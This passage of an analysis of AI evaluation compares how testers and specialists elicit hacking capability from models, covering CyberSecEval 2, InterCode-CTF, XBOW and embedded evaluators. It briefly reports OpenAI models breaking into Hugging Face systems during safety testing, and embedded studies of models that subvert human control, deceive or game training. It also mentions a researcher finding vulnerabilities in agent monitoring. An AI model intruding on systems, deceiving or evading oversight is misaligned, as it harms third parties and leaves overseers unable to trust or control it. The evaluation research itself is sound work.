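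In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 working days, so even the longest window would only roughly match the European figure. For a government team that would otherwise have six days, a full 30 would be worth 0.70b, as much as the whole loss from a five-way split. The extra days would not by themselves give the team more biologists or hackers.

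With a longer window, developers may have to delay a release and assign staff to supervise the testers. A model may also change so much during 20 business days that the testers describe a version nobody releases. Charnock and colleagues add that time and access depend on each other. Testers with only a few days cannot read and use much extra information about a model, and a month of sending prompts may not reveal what they could learn by fine-tuning the model or inspecting its internal workings.

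### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have recently gone further by letting outsiders work inside the company. A team from METR has started to receive employee-like access at Anthropic, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). The team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto its conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture.

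METR published its first results from this access in November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined only how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. The evaluators learned more than they could have by testing through an outside connection, but readers have to take much of it on trust.

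OpenAI announced its own programme in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors of the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Transluce, which develops tools for studying AI behaviour, has six weeks on site. Its task, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, is to review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to game the training process.

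OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but also judged that the pilot fell short of the pledge. Even so, four months is far longer than 20 business days, the most any developer was previously known to give outsiders.

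These programmes give evaluators more access, and some also give them more time, but mainly to study what models might do of their own accord. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents that arose earlier in development, such as when OpenAI's models, during safety testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That is a good reason to put evaluators inside a company, but it does not show how much help a determined user could get from a released model with chemistry or hacking. SecureBio's work with Anthropic may help answer that question for biology.

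This kind of access might still help with misuse if a few people could concentrate on a narrow target. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. No other team tried the same job from outside or in less time, so it is unclear how much focus, access and skill each contributed to the result.

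There is still a shortage of people to do the testing. METR is one of the assessors at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* it examined the most capable internal models of four companies in four weeks. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, told reporters that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

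METR's tests of several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen show that a shortage of people can limit testing even when access is no obstacle. Anyone could download the weights, so METR did not have to finish before a release or share a connection. It still spent only about one working day on elicitation for each model, less than for some earlier ones, and warned that other scaffolds might do much better. An attacker working alone on one of these models for a month would have spent about twenty times as long.

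## Two hacking benchmarks re-run by specialist teams

Sometimes a second team re-runs a benchmark and puts far more work into it than the first team did. If both teams test the same model, the difference between their scores is a rough measure of what the first team missed. Google's Project Zero re-ran part of CyberSecEval 2 this way in 2024, and Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI hacking, re-ran InterCode-CTF later that year. In each case, a model that had failed most of a set of tasks in the original set-up solved nearly all of them in a better one.

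### CyberSecEval 2

Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a broad suite of security tests for language models, in April 2024. It tests whether models help with cyberattacks, refuse harmless requests, misuse a code interpreter, follow text meant to override their instructions, and exploit software vulnerabilities (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024).

Bhatt and colleagues mostly used small, randomly generated programs for the exploitation tests, so that models could not have memorised the answers. In the buffer-overflow tasks, the model has to supply an input that overflows the memory reserved for it and changes a value stored nearby. The model gets half a point for changing the value and a full point for changing it to the right number. Most models scored zero on these tasks. The researchers concluded that "none of the LLMs do very well" on the exploitation tests and that models in their present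 state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

Glazunov and Brand are members of Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. They considered the tasks unrealistically difficult in this form because the model received a whole source file and had to reply with a single string in a fixed format. It could not write out any reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss, whereas human researchers make a guess, test it and revise it.

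Bhatt and colleagues tested models this way to compare them at their default settings, and they deliberately assumed nothing about the software around a model. This is a fair way to rank models, but an attacker can add whatever software helps.

### What Naptime added

Glazunov and Brand had been working since mid-2023 on Naptime, a scaffold for finding vulnerabilities, especially variants of known ones. It imitates the way a human researcher works. The model can reason at length before it acts, view any part of the program in a code browser, and write short Python scripts, for instance to do exact arithmetic. It can also use a debugger to run the program on an input of its choice and watch what happens. When the model reports success, Naptime checks the result automatically. The model makes several independent attempts at each task because Glazunov and Brand had found that it explored different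 ideas very inefficiently within one attempt.

They applied Naptime to the two parts of CyberSecEval 2 that deal with memory errors in C and C++. They also ran Meta's original prompt up to 20 times per task, which helps to separate the effect of Naptime from the effect of trying more often. These are their buffer-overflow scores, where 1.00 is perfect:

| Set-up | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
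|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 1 try | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Original prompt, 10 tries | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Original prompt, 20 tries | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Naptime, 1 try | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Naptime, 10 tries | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Naptime, 20 tries | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Meta had reported a score of 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo. The capability gap between that score and Project Zero's was 0.95, almost the largest the scale allows.

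Repetition alone helped GPT-4 Turbo only a little. With 20 tries at the original prompt, it scored 0.20, all from half-solved tasks in which it had varied the length of its input enough to land in the right range. Glazunov and Brand expected this approach to level off at around 0.50. A single try with Naptime scored 0.71. Such a try can take up to 16 steps, so it uses more computing than one answer to the original prompt, but probably fewer model calls than 20 answers.

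GPT-4 Turbo's score rose by 0.98 between one try with the original prompt and ten tries with Naptime. Naptime accounts for 0.69 of that gain if it is added before the extra tries and 0.88 if it is added after them, or roughly 70 to 90 percent. Naptime introduced the debugger and other tools at the same time as it let the model reason, so the scores do not show how much each contributed.

Naptime barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.19 after 20 tries with the original prompt and 0.21 after 20 with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand thought that smaller models had trouble combining several tools reliably. But they also noticed that neither prompt told the model that it had to exploit a vulnerability. When they added one sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. A tester who never tried that sentence could easily have concluded that the model lacked the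 skill.

### Smaller gains and faulty tasks

In CyberSecEval 2's "advanced memory corruption" tasks, the model has to make a program crash. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper and 0.76 after 20 tries with Naptime. (Project Zero's summary gives the starting point as 0.24, apparently the best score that Meta had reported for any model.)

Part of this gain came from better detection of successes. Glazunov and Brand added a standard tool that makes memory errors crash a program more consistently. With Meta's prompt and a single try, that change alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.16 to 0.32, presumably because some of its inputs had corrupted memory without causing a crash. One try with Naptime scored only 0.36, so on these tasks the scaffold helped much less when the model had only one try.

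Some of the tasks were also faulty. A check in the generated programs crashed them on certain ordinary invalid inputs, which gave models an easy solution Meta had not intended. After Glazunov and Brand removed the check, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell only from 0.60 to 0.58. Poor test design can therefore overstate a model's capability as well as understate it.

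On the corrected tasks, the return on extra effort also depended on the scaffold. With Meta's prompt and the crash-detection tool, going from one try to ten raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.26 to 0.32, and ten more tries added nothing. With Naptime, going from one try to ten raised it from 0.32 to 0.51. In the logarithmic model, b is 6 points with Meta's prompt and 19 with Naptime. Dividing the tries equally among five domains would lower the score by about 4 points with Meta's prompt and 13 with Naptime. An evaluator who measures b with a poor scaffold will therefore underestimate how much a better-equipped attacker gains by spending more.

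The scores with Naptime may not have been the highest possible either. On the uncorrected tasks, doubling the maximum number of steps to 32 raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 0.60 to 0.76.

Glazunov and Brand warned against reading too much into these results. Every task contained a bug, and the model could always reach it with a single input. In real research, much of the work is deciding where to look in a large, complex system. They thought such tools still needed substantial progress before they could make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work. Meta was also cautious in its next suite, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, published in August 2024. Meta found that its new Llama 3 405B model outperformed the comparison models on an exploitation task but had no "breakthrough exploitation capabilities".

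### From Naptime to Big Sleep

Naptime became Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind. In early October 2024, the team reported a vulnerability that Big Sleep had found in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which months earlier had scored 0.01 on the buffer-overflow tasks when given one attempt with Meta's prompt.

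The team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that the developers might not have fixed. This task was much narrower than a risk domain, since the agent looked at one program and had a specific starting point for each search. The team thought this suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search. It could not rediscover the flaw with 150 processor-hours of fuzzing, but still thought a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

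Later results were more impressive, but their causes are harder to identify. *A summer of security* (Walker, July 2025) reports that Big Sleep found another SQLite vulnerability, one that only attackers had known about. Information from Google's threat-intelligence staff helped the search. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), Big Sleep and a related tool now check changes to Chrome every 24 hours, and in May 2026 Google stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users.

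Chrome's security team also built a scaffold in early 2026. It can use several models and draws on a knowledge base of the browser's known vulnerabilities and full code history. One of the flaws it found had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. By then Google had newer models, better tools and more data than in 2024, so these discoveries cannot show how much focus alone contributed.

### InterCode-CTF

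InterCode-CTF consists of 100 capture-the-flag tasks from picoCTF, a high-school-level practice platform. *InterCode* (2023) introduced the tasks to demonstrate a general framework for testing coding agents. GPT-4 solved 40 in the original experiment. In March 2024, Google DeepMind left out some tasks and reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of the remaining 81. EnIGMA, a scaffold with specialised interactive tools, solved 72 of 100 that September. In December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov et al., 2024) reported that Palisade's much simpler agent had solved 81 of 85.

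The solve rate rose from 40% to 95%, with a dip to 29% in between. However, the testers used different models and different sets of tasks. Palisade left out 15 tasks, mostly because they needed internet resources that were no longer available. If those tasks count as failures, Palisade solved 81 of 100, and its lead over EnIGMA shrinks from 23 percentage points to nine.

Palisade's own experiments allow a fairer comparison. In a set-up based on the original one, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks in a single attempt and 43 within ten attempts. With Palisade's best design and five attempts, it solved 79. Replacing GPT-4o with the stronger o1-preview for the planning step brought the total to 81. (Palisade later attributed the original 40 percent to GPT-4o, but it was the older GPT-4's score.)

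In the original set-up, the model could see only its last five commands and their results, with each result cut to 500 characters, and it had ten turns to finish. Agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. Palisade gave the model its full history, let it see more of each result, allowed more turns and installed software it had tried to use. The biggest improvement came from ReAct, a prompting method in which the model writes down a thought before each command. Palisade also had the model make a plan partway through.

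Most of the gain did not come from more computing. When Palisade cut its best agent from 30 turns per attempt to 10, the agent still solved 77 tasks with five attempts at each, or at most 50 turns per task. GPT-4o in the original design solved 43 with ten attempts and up to 100 turns per task. Palisade's agent did use o1-preview for planning, but that added only two tasks when Palisade tested it separately.

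When Turtayev and colleagues removed the changes one at a time, the agent solved between two and eight fewer tasks each time, so no single change was essential. The largest loss came from removing a feature that made GPT-4o give its answers and commands in a reliable format. With five attempts, the agent could apparently work around the loss of most individual changes. Even GPT-4o mini, a smaller and weaker model, solved 71 tasks in Palisade's design with o1-preview doing the planning, far more than the 26 that GPT-4o solved in one attempt with the original set-up.

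Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. Turtayev and colleagues asked an agent to submit flags without doing the tasks, and it got nine right. Seven of those tasks seemed easy enough to solve immediately, but the other two were suspicious, and an agent also sometimes guessed flags that belonged to other tasks. Memorised answers would have helped in the original set-up too, so they are unlikely to explain most of the improvement, but they make the 95 percent score a less reliable measure of hacking skill. The benchmark is now too easy for strong models, but researchers still use it to test small models run locally, as in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026).

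### Palisade's open competitions

Palisade then invited other people to do the elicitation. In March 2025 it added AI entrants to two hacking competitions on the Hack The Box platform. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, gave these results:

| | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
|---|---|---|
| Teams registered | 403 | 8,129 |
| Teams that solved at least one challenge | 158 | 3,994 |
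| AI entrants | 7 agents from 6 teams | 4 agents from 2 teams |
| Best AI result | 19 of 20 challenges | 20 of 62 challenges |
| Best AI rank | 20th | 859th |

AI vs. Humans had a prize pool of $7,500. Its best agent finished in the top 5 percent of registered teams and the top 13 percent of teams that solved at least one challenge. The best agent at Cyber Apocalypse placed 859th of 8,129, which Petrov and Volkov report as the top 10 percent, though it is closer to 11. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, that agent was in the top 22 percent. Many registered teams may hardly have played, so the figures for active teams are probably more meaningful.

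Palisade had chosen the challenges for AI vs. Humans so that the agent from its InterCode-CTF work would solve about half of them. That specialist agent, then a few months old, solved 14 of 20. Four other agents solved 19, including Claude Code, a general-purpose coding product given only a prompt written for such competitions.

The developers of CAI, the top AI entrant, had spent about 500 hours on its scaffold, while a participant called Imperturbable spent 17 hours adapting EnIGMA and Claude Code. Both entrants solved 19 of the 20 challenges, though Imperturbable was slower. In the logarithmic model, a 29-fold difference in effort should make a difference of almost 1.5b. The competition was a poor test of that, because both agents were one challenge away from a perfect score. The 17 hours also exclude the work other people had put into EnIGMA and Claude Code.

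The difference was much larger at Cyber Apocalypse, where CAI solved 20 challenges and Palisade's Claude Code agent solved 5. About two thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with an outside machine, which Palisade had not designed its software to do. The component it lacked is a real example of the specialist tool in the earlier model. Without it, a skilled team with a strong agent missed most of the available points. The team would presumably have built it if they had prepared specifically for this competition.

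Even CAI's rank may understate its ability. Its developers' later paper, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), ranks it 22nd after three hours and lists its playing time as three hours, while the event ran from 21 to 26 March. However, CAI may have had some human help in the first competition. Petrov and Volkov describe the entrants as fully autonomous, but *CAI* (2025), also by CAI's developers, describes the agent as mostly autonomous, with minimal human supervision.

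Petrov and Volkov propose elicitation bounties, in which a developer or government offers prizes to whoever gets the best performance out of AI on a set of tasks. Evaluators would then no longer depend on one team's assumptions. Hundreds of hacking competitions are held each year, so organisers could add AI entrants to them at modest cost.

Such bounties cost more than the $7,500 pool suggests. Even if CAI's developers had won all of it, they would have earned $15 an hour for their 500 hours of work. They had presumably built their scaffold for other purposes, and a bounty for biology or persuasion might not attract entrants with equally suitable tools. Palisade also invited nine companies that work on offensive AI, but none took part. CAI's developers had approached Palisade themselves. Larger prizes might attract more specialists. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year AI Cyber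 Challenge that rewarded finding and fixing vulnerabilities. It paid the top three teams $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second.

Public bounties also pose a timing problem, because they are easiest to run on models that anyone can use, but evaluators need the results before release. A developer could give selected teams early access, but it would have fewer entrants and would have to trust them with an unreleased model.

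### How much was focus and how much was repair

Most of the gain in both benchmarks probably came from fixing unsuitable set-ups. Any competent evaluator, even one who doesn't specialise in hacking, could let a model reason, show it the full results of its commands, give it time to submit an answer and tell it what the task is. Newer methods explain little of the gain, since researchers had published both ReAct and the finding that step-by-step reasoning improves models' performance before either benchmark's first low score. The main exception is the formatting feature that came with GPT-4o, which accounted for a gain of eight tasks.

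Budgets do not seem to have been decisive either. According to Petrov and Volkov, Palisade's work on InterCode-CTF took five weeks, and the paper credits one of its four authors with designing and implementing the experiments. If that person worked full-time, the total was about 25 working days, plus the others' help. Five people, each taking one domain, could do as much in five domains in the same five weeks. An evaluator could therefore make improvements of this size without covering fewer domains, at least where software can check the answers.

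Focus may still have helped Glazunov and Brand find what needed repair. They discovered the missing instruction by reading what the models had done, and the faulty tasks by reviewing the results. People who have to run a dozen other tests have less time for that. Project Zero also knew from its own work which tools a researcher needs, and a team without that experience might not have thought of a debugger. This reflects expertise as much as focus, and the published results are not enough to separate the two.

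There is only weak evidence that CyberSecEval 2's scores were low because Meta's suite covered many risks. Bhatt and colleagues chose to test models without any particular software around them, and they might have done the same in a suite that covered only memory errors. Meta has not published how many hours it spent on each part, so it is unclear whether the team lacked time for a better set-up or did not want one.

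### Models of 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have reported a 2025 or 2026 model rising from almost zero to a perfect score on the same tasks. One likely reason is that most of what Naptime and Palisade added is now standard. Coding agents such as Claude Code already reason before they act, run commands, read the results and try again, so testers who start with one already have most of those additions. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where a larger token budget and other scaffolds brought little or no improvement, fits this explanation.

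Specialists still report strong results with recent models, but usually without a comparison to show what their work added. *Cybersecurity AI* reports that CAI captured 41 of 45 flags at a competition called Neurogrid and won $50,000, but this result doesn't show how well a plain agent with the same model would have done. Anthropic entered Claude in several competitions during 2025, and its report *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) says Claude often finished in the top quarter but fell behind the best human teams on the hardest challenges. A closer comparison comes from XBOW, a company whose automated hacking platform got better results from GPT-5 than OpenAI's own tests had suggested.

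## OpenAI's GPT-5 tests and XBOW's results with the same model

OpenAI published its safety assessment of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and concluded that the model was about as good at hacking as o3, its previous reasoning model. Eight days later, XBOW reported that GPT-5 had made its hacking system far more effective. XBOW does only automated penetration testing, which means attacking a customer's systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses, while OpenAI had several risk domains to cover. The companies compared GPT-5 with different models on different tasks, so the difference between their results doesn't directly measure the benefit of focusing on one goal.

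### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers biological, chemical and cyber risk, as well as everyday problems such as factual errors, flattery and harmful advice. OpenAI treated the model as High capability in biology and chemistry, which brings extra safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached that level. It did not treat the model as High capability in cyber.

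OpenAI ran two kinds of cyber tests on GPT-5. One was a set of more than a hundred public capture-the-flag tasks, which the model attempted on a Linux machine with common hacking tools. OpenAI ran each task 16 times and reported how often a model would succeed at least once in 12 attempts. The main reasoning version of GPT-5 did not improve on earlier models, and o3 was still the best on professional-level tasks.

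The other was a cyber range with five scenarios, four easier and one of medium difficulty. The main version solved none of them in 30 trials each. When OpenAI gave it a rough plan of the attack, it occasionally solved two of the easier ones.

A smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, did better. It solved one scenario twice without help and, with hints, became the first model to solve the medium scenario. OpenAI thought the larger model probably did worse because it typically spent less time working on its solutions. If so, its score of zero partly reflects how it approached the task, and a scaffold that kept it working might have raised the score.

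A model could also fail all 30 trials despite having a modest success rate. If it succeeded 9 percent of the time, it would still fail 30 times in a row in about one of every 17 sets of trials. Similarly, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which can use a browser and other tools, had failed one scenario in all 16 trials of an earlier test and then solved it once in 30 trials. OpenAI wrote that its capture-the-flag results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", because better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially.

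### Irregular's test

OpenAI also had Irregular, an outside security company then called Pattern Labs, test GPT-5's hacking skill. Irregular gave the model up to 50 turns on each challenge and used elicitation techniques meant to get its best performance. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. Irregular concluded that the model would help a moderately skilled attacker only to a limited extent.

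Irregular's tests, unlike OpenAI's, showed progress over o3. GPT-5 solved several challenges that o3 had failed, did better on those both models could solve, and got further with some of the hard ones. Irregular reported that GPT-5 planned several steps ahead better than its predecessors but was unreliable. Sometimes it identified the right approach but did not follow it, either because it had low confidence in the approach or because it switched to simpler ideas that did not work.

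A coordinator that keeps track of promising leads might help with exactly this weakness, and XBOW's system has one.

### XBOW's system and its results

XBOW's system attacks websites without human help. Its coordinator records findings about a site, decides which leads to follow and gives narrow jobs to agents that specialise in different types of flaw. The agents use tools that XBOW designed for language models, which have trouble operating the software that human testers use. Other programs check that an attack works before XBOW reports it.

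Before GPT-5, the system's best results came from a combination of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini. At each step it picked one of the two at random to choose the next action, and neither model could tell that the other had written part of the conversation. XBOW then replaced this combination with GPT-5, as de Moor and Ziegler reported in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (2025):

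| Measure | Sonnet and Gemini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
| Median number of steps to a working exploit | 24 | 17 |
| Share of the other set-up's vulnerabilities found in a single run | 23% | 70% |
| False positives in tests for one type of flaw | 18% | 0% |

If the 23 and 70 percent figures come from the same pair of runs, GPT-5 found about three times as many vulnerabilities in total. XBOW also repeated a live demonstration from the Black Hat security conference, in which its system attacked real websites from HackerOne, a platform where companies invite hackers to report flaws. With GPT-5, the system broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time. The demonstration was much shorter than a normal penetration test, and XBOW found that its checking software occasionally accepted one type of false finding from GPT-5.

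### What the two assessments can show together

XBOW kept its system the same and changed the model, so the rise from 55 to 79 percent is the effect of replacing Sonnet and Gemini with GPT-5, not a measure of how much the system added to GPT-5. Measuring the capability gap would require running GPT-5 on the same tasks in both OpenAI's set-up and XBOW's. Project Zero made this kind of comparison when it tested Naptime on Meta's benchmark. XBOW did not run OpenAI's tests, and de Moor and Ziegler say they do not dispute OpenAI's assessment.

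However, XBOW saw a large jump between models where OpenAI's tests showed none. The choice of comparison model probably does not explain this difference. XBOW gave no score for o3, but de Moor and Ziegler wrote that they had got little out of it and called the Sonnet and Gemini combination their best engine so far. Early reasoning models tended to think at length about where a flaw might be instead of exploring the site. GPT-5's improvement would therefore probably have looked even larger in a comparison with o3.

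A more likely explanation is that OpenAI's tests could not detect the kind of improvement XBOW saw. On the cyber range, o3 and the main version of GPT-5 both scored zero without help, so the scores could not show any progress short of a complete solution. On the capture-the-flag tasks, allowing 12 attempts hides differences in consistency. A model that solves a task 30 percent of the time will succeed at least once in 12 independent attempts about 99 percent of the time, and one that solves it 60 percent of the time will do so almost always. XBOW reported two main improvements in GPT-5, which were greater consistency and the ability to find more elusive flaws.

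GPT-5 may also have improved more on websites than on the other skills OpenAI tested, such as cryptography and the analysis of compiled programs.

Part of the jump may come from how XBOW limited each attempt. *Agents Built From Alloys* (Ziegler, 2025) reports that XBOW typically stopped an attempt after 80 steps, however much the model did in each one. GPT-5 wrote unusually long sequences of commands in a single step, so this limit favoured it. The live comparison avoids this problem because both set-ups had the same amount of time, but it was a single demonstration.

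XBOW sells the system it described, so it had an obvious reason to publish a result in which a model that looked ordinary elsewhere did very well on its platform. It also used an internal benchmark. The figures are still useful as a specialist's before-and-after comparison, but they are weaker evidence than an independent team could have provided.

XBOW's results cast doubt on the finding that GPT-5 was no better than o3. They cast much less doubt on OpenAI's decision not to rate GPT-5 as High in cyber, and they don't show that the decision was wrong. The High rating is for a model that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. Finding and exploiting flaws in live websites on its own, as XBOW's system did, sounds similar, but the system had already been doing this with Sonnet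 and Gemini, and OpenAI regards flaws in web applications as less relevant to large operations than flaws in operating systems.

### A system that was ready before the model

XBOW could report results within eight days because it had built its system long before GPT-5 appeared. In November 2024, XBOW (2024) reported that the system had solved 85 percent of 104 new test tasks, about as many as XBOW thought an experienced human tester could solve in a week. By July 2025 the system had become so good at these tasks that XBOW was using harder ones. XBOW had also designed the system from the start so that it could swap models.

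An attacker could prepare in the same way. Evaluators may have two weeks to test a model before its release, while an attacker with a mature system benefits from a year or more of earlier work as well as anything they do after the release. Evaluators also build tools in advance, but XBOW had spent all that time on one kind of attack.

This also gave XBOW time to find better methods. In the spring of 2025, its success rate on the harder benchmark rose from 25 to 40 and then 55 percent as it adopted newer models and began to combine them. It also found that two separate runs of the Sonnet and Gemini combination together solved 68.8 percent of the tasks, compared with about 55 percent for one run. In the logarithmic model, that makes b about 46 points, far more than the 10 points in the earlier example. A single run with GPT-5 still did better than two runs of the older combination.

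It is unclear how much of XBOW's performance came from focus. The company also had expert staff, money and a long time to work, and it has not published what its system cost. A general evaluator with the same resources for cyber might have built something just as good.

Instead of building such a system themselves, developers can give a specialist early access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this with XBOW in 2026. XBOW had GPT-5.5 for a couple of weeks before publishing its results in April. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked XBOW to help assess Claude Mythos Preview before the model was generally available, and that XBOW assigned ten experts to the work.

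Even a ready-made system needs some adjustment for each new model. Ziegler explained in *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals* (2026) that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at first seemed worse than its predecessor in XBOW's tests because XBOW had limited the number of steps and Opus 4.7 took smaller ones. With an equal token budget, it got further than the older model. XBOW then began experimenting with a prompt that asked for more ambitious steps. A specialist who missed this difference would have underestimated the model, even with excellent tools.

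### OpenAI's later ratings

OpenAI first treated a model as High capability in cyber in February 2026. In March it gave the same rating to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI was not certain that the model had dangerous cyber capabilities, but could not rule them out because the model had reached the warning thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. OpenAI therefore added safeguards despite the uncertainty. To make an inability argument instead, it would have had to show that the model lacked these capabilities.

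Scores had risen quickly by then. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an intermediate model, had solved all five scenarios that the main version of GPT-5 could not solve without help, and GPT-5.4 Thinking solved 11 of the 15 scenarios in an enlarged cyber range. OpenAI gave each model 16 trials per scenario and counted one success as a pass. It repeated its warning that the results were lower bounds and added that longer runs or further training might reveal more capability.

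Irregular's results also improved with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which solved 14 of 17 medium challenges and all five hard ones. But it had up to 1,000 turns on each challenge, 20 times as many as GPT-5, and a way to condense its earlier work so that it could keep going. GPT-5 had neither in Irregular's published test, so the two results do not show how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from better elicitation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a benchmark added later, in which the model has to reach a goal on a real system without being told where to look or how to attack.

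In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical in cyber, the level above High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, "with the right tools and access", the model can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI used both benchmarks and expert assessments. In the expert assessments, Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger safeguards, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, have also beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, as Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026).

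### Whether newer models need a specialist system

Newer models did much better in XBOW's 2026 tests. GPT-5 missed 40 percent of known vulnerabilities, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 missed 18 percent and GPT-5.5 missed 10 percent (Ziegler, 2026, *GPT-5.5*). Mythos Preview missed 42 percent fewer than Opus 4.6, which would also put it at about 10 percent. These figures are not comparable with XBOW's 2025 results. GPT-5 passed 79 percent of the 2025 benchmark, so XBOW must have changed the tasks or the conditions since then.

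GPT-5.5 did better without a website's source code than GPT-5 did with it. A newer model can therefore make up for having much less information, and may also make up for poorer tools. OpenAI's results also suggest this, since GPT-5.4 Thinking solved most of the cyber range with standard hacking tools and ordinary software for running commands.

Mythos Preview also did well outside XBOW's system. Some of XBOW's testers used it in Claude Code, and one said it came closer than any earlier model to working when told just to go find something. By the end of the first week, the testers had found quite a few new vulnerabilities in open-source software. Ziegler still concluded that the model needs the right scaffold and tools to reach its full potential. XBOW's published scores don't compare the same model on the same tasks in XBOW's system and Claude Code, so they don't measure how much XBOW's system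 helps.

XBOW did test one part of its set-up, access to the live website, by removing it. This reduced Mythos Preview's performance more than removing access to the website's code, even though all the flaws in the benchmark were visible in the code. Other models' performance fell even more without the live site. But an attacker can usually reach a public website with ordinary software, so the experiment shows the value of trying things out on a live site and provides little evidence about XBOW's special tools.

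An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence for the value of coordination. Agents that each searched their own part of 15 open-source projects found 21 vulnerabilities, while agents that shared information found 266, according to CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*. The agents that shared information apparently used 27 million tokens, compared with 6.5 million for the others, but still found about three times as many vulnerabilities per token.

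XBOW argues that a model alone is not enough. *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* (Ford, 2026) lists what the company's system adds, including memory over long investigations, checks on findings, and safety controls. Much of this matters more to a paying customer than to a criminal. Ciccone, also writing for XBOW, concedes in *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?* (2026) that a model alone might be enough for an attacker, who needs only one way in.

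A cheaper model is sometimes the better choice for an attacker too. XBOW found that an agent using a cheaper model for longer could be more accurate than Mythos Preview at a lower estimated cost. Ziegler told CyberScoop that this had not worked six months earlier, because cheaper models got lost on long, complex tasks. Now that they can handle such tasks, an attacker with a fixed budget can buy many more attempts at one target.

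## The UK AI Security Institute's tests with larger token budgets

A larger token budget allows longer attempts or more of them. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much this helps by running the same models on the same tasks with increasingly large token budgets. The results give measured values for the slope b, the gain in score from each tenfold increase in effort, at least when the effort is computing.

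### One long attempt or several short ones

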